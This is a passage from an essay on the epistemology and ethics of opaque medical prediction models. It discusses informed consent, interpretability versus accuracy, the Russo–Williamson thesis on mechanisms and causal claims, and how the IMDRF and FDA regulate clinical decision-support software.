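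Holm accepts that validation is sometimes enough, but not when a doctor and a patient have to reach a decision together. Holm uses an example from Bjerring and Busch, in which a system recommends that a patient called Mary have both breasts removed to treat her cancer and gives chemotherapy and hormone treatment much lower chances of success. Her doctor can tell her the side effects of each option and how accurate the system is, but nobody can tell her why it rated surgery's chances so much higher. Holm thinks Mary needs that explanation to make an informed choice.

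In a related case, Bjerring and Busch suppose that a network has estimated Mary's risk of an aggressive breast cancer at 92%, and that she asks why her risk is so high. Her question is about her body, but Holm's Explanation View requires only an account of why the model produced the figure. A doctor could meet that requirement with a chart of the five measurements that contributed most to the figure and still not know why those measurements are associated with cancer, which would leave Mary's question unanswered.

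Blackman and Veerapen doubt that informed consent requires either kind of answer. Doctors diagnose some diseases as idiopathic, meaning the cause is unknown, and reach other diagnoses only by ruling out the alternatives. Patients with such diagnoses routinely consent to treatment, and writers on consent do not see this as a problem. On this view, patients need to understand the likely benefits and harms.

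This is a strong reply to anyone who insists on a mechanism, but it works less well for a bare prediction. A patient with an idiopathic disease usually has symptoms or abnormal findings, so there is little doubt that something is wrong. If Mary feels well and her scans are clear, the predicted number is the only evidence that something is wrong with her.

When choosing between treatments, Mary would probably benefit most from knowing how similar women fared after surgery, chemotherapy and hormone treatment, preferably in randomised trials. Neither an explanation of the network nor a biological theory would provide this information. With reliable figures, she could weigh a better chance of survival against the loss of her breasts without knowing why one treatment worked better.

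Holm also points out that, whether or not validation is enough without a mechanism, a treatment decision depends partly on what the patient values. Someone might refuse the treatment with the best results because it would end an activity that makes her life worth living. A model's output can't determine whether the treatment is worth that loss to her, however accurate the output is and however well the doctor understands it.

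### From accuracy to benefit

London wrote that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice", because less accurate tools lead to more deaths. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) argue that a blanket preference for accuracy could be lethal too, because patients benefit from an accurate prediction only if clinicians respond to it sensibly.

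Suppose 100 patients have a treatable disease. An opaque model detects 90 of them, but doctors act on half of its correct alerts, so 45 patients are treated. A readable model detects 80, and doctors act on 70% of its correct alerts, so 56 patients are treated. The less accurate model does more good, at least if the two raise similar numbers of false alarms.

Hatherley and colleagues support this possibility with research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing the algorithm do well. Experts are especially prone to it, as are people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake or who find it opaque. Hatherley and colleagues think clinicians' preference for readable models may be justified. Even if it is only a prejudice, they argue, developers have a reason to accommodate it, because doctors may otherwise not use the tools.

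This argument depends on how clinicians behave, and explanations did not consistently improve their performance in the experiments described earlier. Hatherley and colleagues themselves criticise explanations added to an opaque model afterwards as approximate and incomplete, and models that are readable from the start may do better. But doctors could also reject a readable model's good advice more confidently if its reasons were unfamiliar to them.

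It is also unclear how much accuracy developers would have to give up to use a readable model. Hatherley and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who thinks there is often no trade-off, especially for medical records whose entries have a clear meaning. Blackman and Veerapen reply that readable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best readable model can never be more accurate than the best model overall. This is true, but developers compare only the few models they have managed to build, and the most accurate of those can be a readable one.

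Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes why a model reached a judgement, from a justification, which shows why the judgement is a good one. This distinction is especially useful for unfamiliar associations. The chart in Zurich explained the patient's risk by showing that creatinine had raised it, but gave no evidence that the model was right to use creatinine. A known mechanism could be part of a justification, but Hatherley and colleagues do not say it must be. Their argument, like the lithium reply, is about the model and the people who use it.

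### The Russo–Williamson thesis

The philosophers of science Federica Russo and Jon Williamson require a mechanism only for claims about causes. Williamson (2019) restates their 2007 thesis in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*. To establish that A causes B, researchers normally have to establish that A and B are correlated even after allowing for confounders, which are other factors linked to both. They also have to establish that there is some mechanism through which A brings about B and which can account for the correlation.

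The thesis conflicts with the way many doctors rank evidence. Howick (2011) notes in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* that the leading hierarchies of evidence leave mechanisms out. According to Williamson, Howick also offers aspirin, general anaesthesia and deep brain stimulation as counterexamples, because doctors accepted them without knowing how they worked.

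Williamson answers that researchers have to establish that a mechanism exists, but need not know its details. Clinical studies can sometimes establish this on their own. If enough large, well-conducted studies find a strong effect, and researchers can rule out chance, bias, confounding and reverse causation, some mechanism must be responsible. Lithium is therefore compatible with the thesis. But Williamson thinks studies rarely meet all these conditions, so researchers usually need other evidence of a mechanism, for instance from laboratory experiments or autopsies.

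One of Williamson's examples concerns newborn babies whose lungs are too immature to supply their blood with oxygen. Early non-randomised studies suggested that a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body raised survival from about 20% to about 80%, and doctors understood very well how it worked. Researchers nevertheless ran at least five randomised trials, and babies in the control groups died. Williamson thinks the evidence was already sufficient before these trials.

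The other example is a deliberately absurd trial. In 2000, someone said a prayer for a randomly chosen group of patients who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996. According to the records, this group had had shorter stays than the rest. Hardly anyone concludes that the prayer worked, because established science rules out a mechanism that acts backwards in time.

Unlike the prayer, an unfamiliar association in a medical model seldom contradicts what doctors know. They don't know of a mechanism linking white blood cells to a later loss of blood supply to the brain, but nothing they know rules one out. Williamson's reasoning gives strong grounds for rejecting a finding when there is good evidence against any mechanism, which is close to what Austin Bradford Hill meant by a lack of coherence. It gives much weaker grounds when nobody has found a mechanism yet.

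### Predicting an outcome and changing it

A prediction by itself is not a causal claim, so the Russo–Williamson thesis does not apply to it. The thesis applies once a doctor acts to change the outcome. Which mechanism matters then depends on what the doctor does.

| Decision | Causal claim behind it | Mechanism that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Order an ultrasound because a model flags the ECG | None; the scan only has to reveal a weak heart | None |
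| Implant a defibrillator because a model flags the ECG | The device prevents deaths among flagged patients | How the device prevents these deaths |
| Suppress extra heartbeats because they predict death | Removing the extra beats prevents deaths | How the extra beats lead to death |

Doctors know how a defibrillator works. To decide whether to implant one, they need to know that flagged patients die from rhythms the device can stop and would not soon die of something else. They do not need to know what produces the slurred wave on the ECG. Evidence of scarring in the heart would help show that these rhythms cause the deaths, but so would recordings of the patients' heart rhythms when they died.

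Clinicians need to know the mechanism behind a predictor when they treat the predictor itself, because they are then assuming that changing it will change the outcome. The CAST investigators made this kind of causal claim and set out to test it. A doctor who tried to protect a patient's brain by lowering creatinine would be making the same kind of claim without a test, and accurate predictions are no evidence for it.

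Williamson also separates establishing a causal claim from acting on it as a precaution. If an action has few downsides, or if failing to act could cause serious harm, doctors may be right to act before anyone has established that it works. The threshold calculation leads to the same conclusion. Doctors can often reasonably act on less evidence than the thesis requires for treating a claim as settled.

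Even for a pure prediction, it helps to know what produces the correlation. Williamson lists ways in which two things can be correlated without one causing the other. One is that people with a certain feature receive different treatment, as the asthmatic patients with pneumonia did. A doctor who knew this could foresee that the prediction would fail if hospitals changed their policy, while a doctor who had only the validation results would not find out until patients started to die.

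Knowledge of causes can partly substitute for tests that nobody has run, such as a test in next year's patients or at a hospital with different practices. The relevant causes may lie in how the hospital works rather than in the patient's body, so a search for biological mechanisms alone could miss them.

*Mechanisms in clinical practice* uses examples from bronchiectasis, a lung condition, to argue that evidence of mechanisms is also important for diagnosing an individual patient, choosing a treatment and judging its effects. A validated risk score gives little help in judging a treatment's effects. If the score falls after treatment, the patient may have improved, or the treatment may only have changed one of the score's inputs.

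### What regulators ask for

Regulators have mostly favored testing. In 2017 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published guidance on evaluating software that serves a medical purpose. Under the guidance, developers must show that the software's output has a "valid clinical association" with the patient's condition, that the software processes its data correctly, and that its output achieves the intended purpose in the intended patients.

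A clinical association can be valid because doctors already accept it or because there is good evidence for it. Developers can usually support a familiar association with guidelines and published studies, but for a new one they have to produce evidence themselves by analysing existing data or running a trial. An unfamiliar association can therefore qualify as valid without a known mechanism. But an analysis of existing records could also make a shared artefact look valid.

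In the United States, a law passed in 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains this condition in guidance issued in 2022 and revised in January 2026. The FDA encourages developers to describe in plain language which patients and inputs the software is for, how it arrives at recommendations, what data it draws on and how well it performed in validation studies.

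A doctor could read all of this without learning of any mechanism in the body, because the condition is about understanding the software and the evidence behind it. But a doctor who can review the basis for a recommendation may still be unable to judge it. The doctors in Zurich could see that creatinine had raised the predicted risk, but they could not tell at the bedside whether it should have.

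The law also sets a condition on the information that the software uses, and the FDA's interpretation of it came closer to favouring familiar associations. Its 2022 guidance interpreted "medical information" about a patient as information whose relevance to the decision is well understood and accepted. A model that used creatinine to predict a brain complication might well have failed to meet this condition.

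Software that fails these tests loses the exemption, but it can still reach the market if its developer meets the FDA's requirements for medical devices. Software that analyses medical images or signals cannot use the exemption, so models that read ECGs or CT scans count as devices however well doctors understand them. The FDA mainly wants evidence that a device is safe and effective, and developers can provide that without knowing the mechanism.
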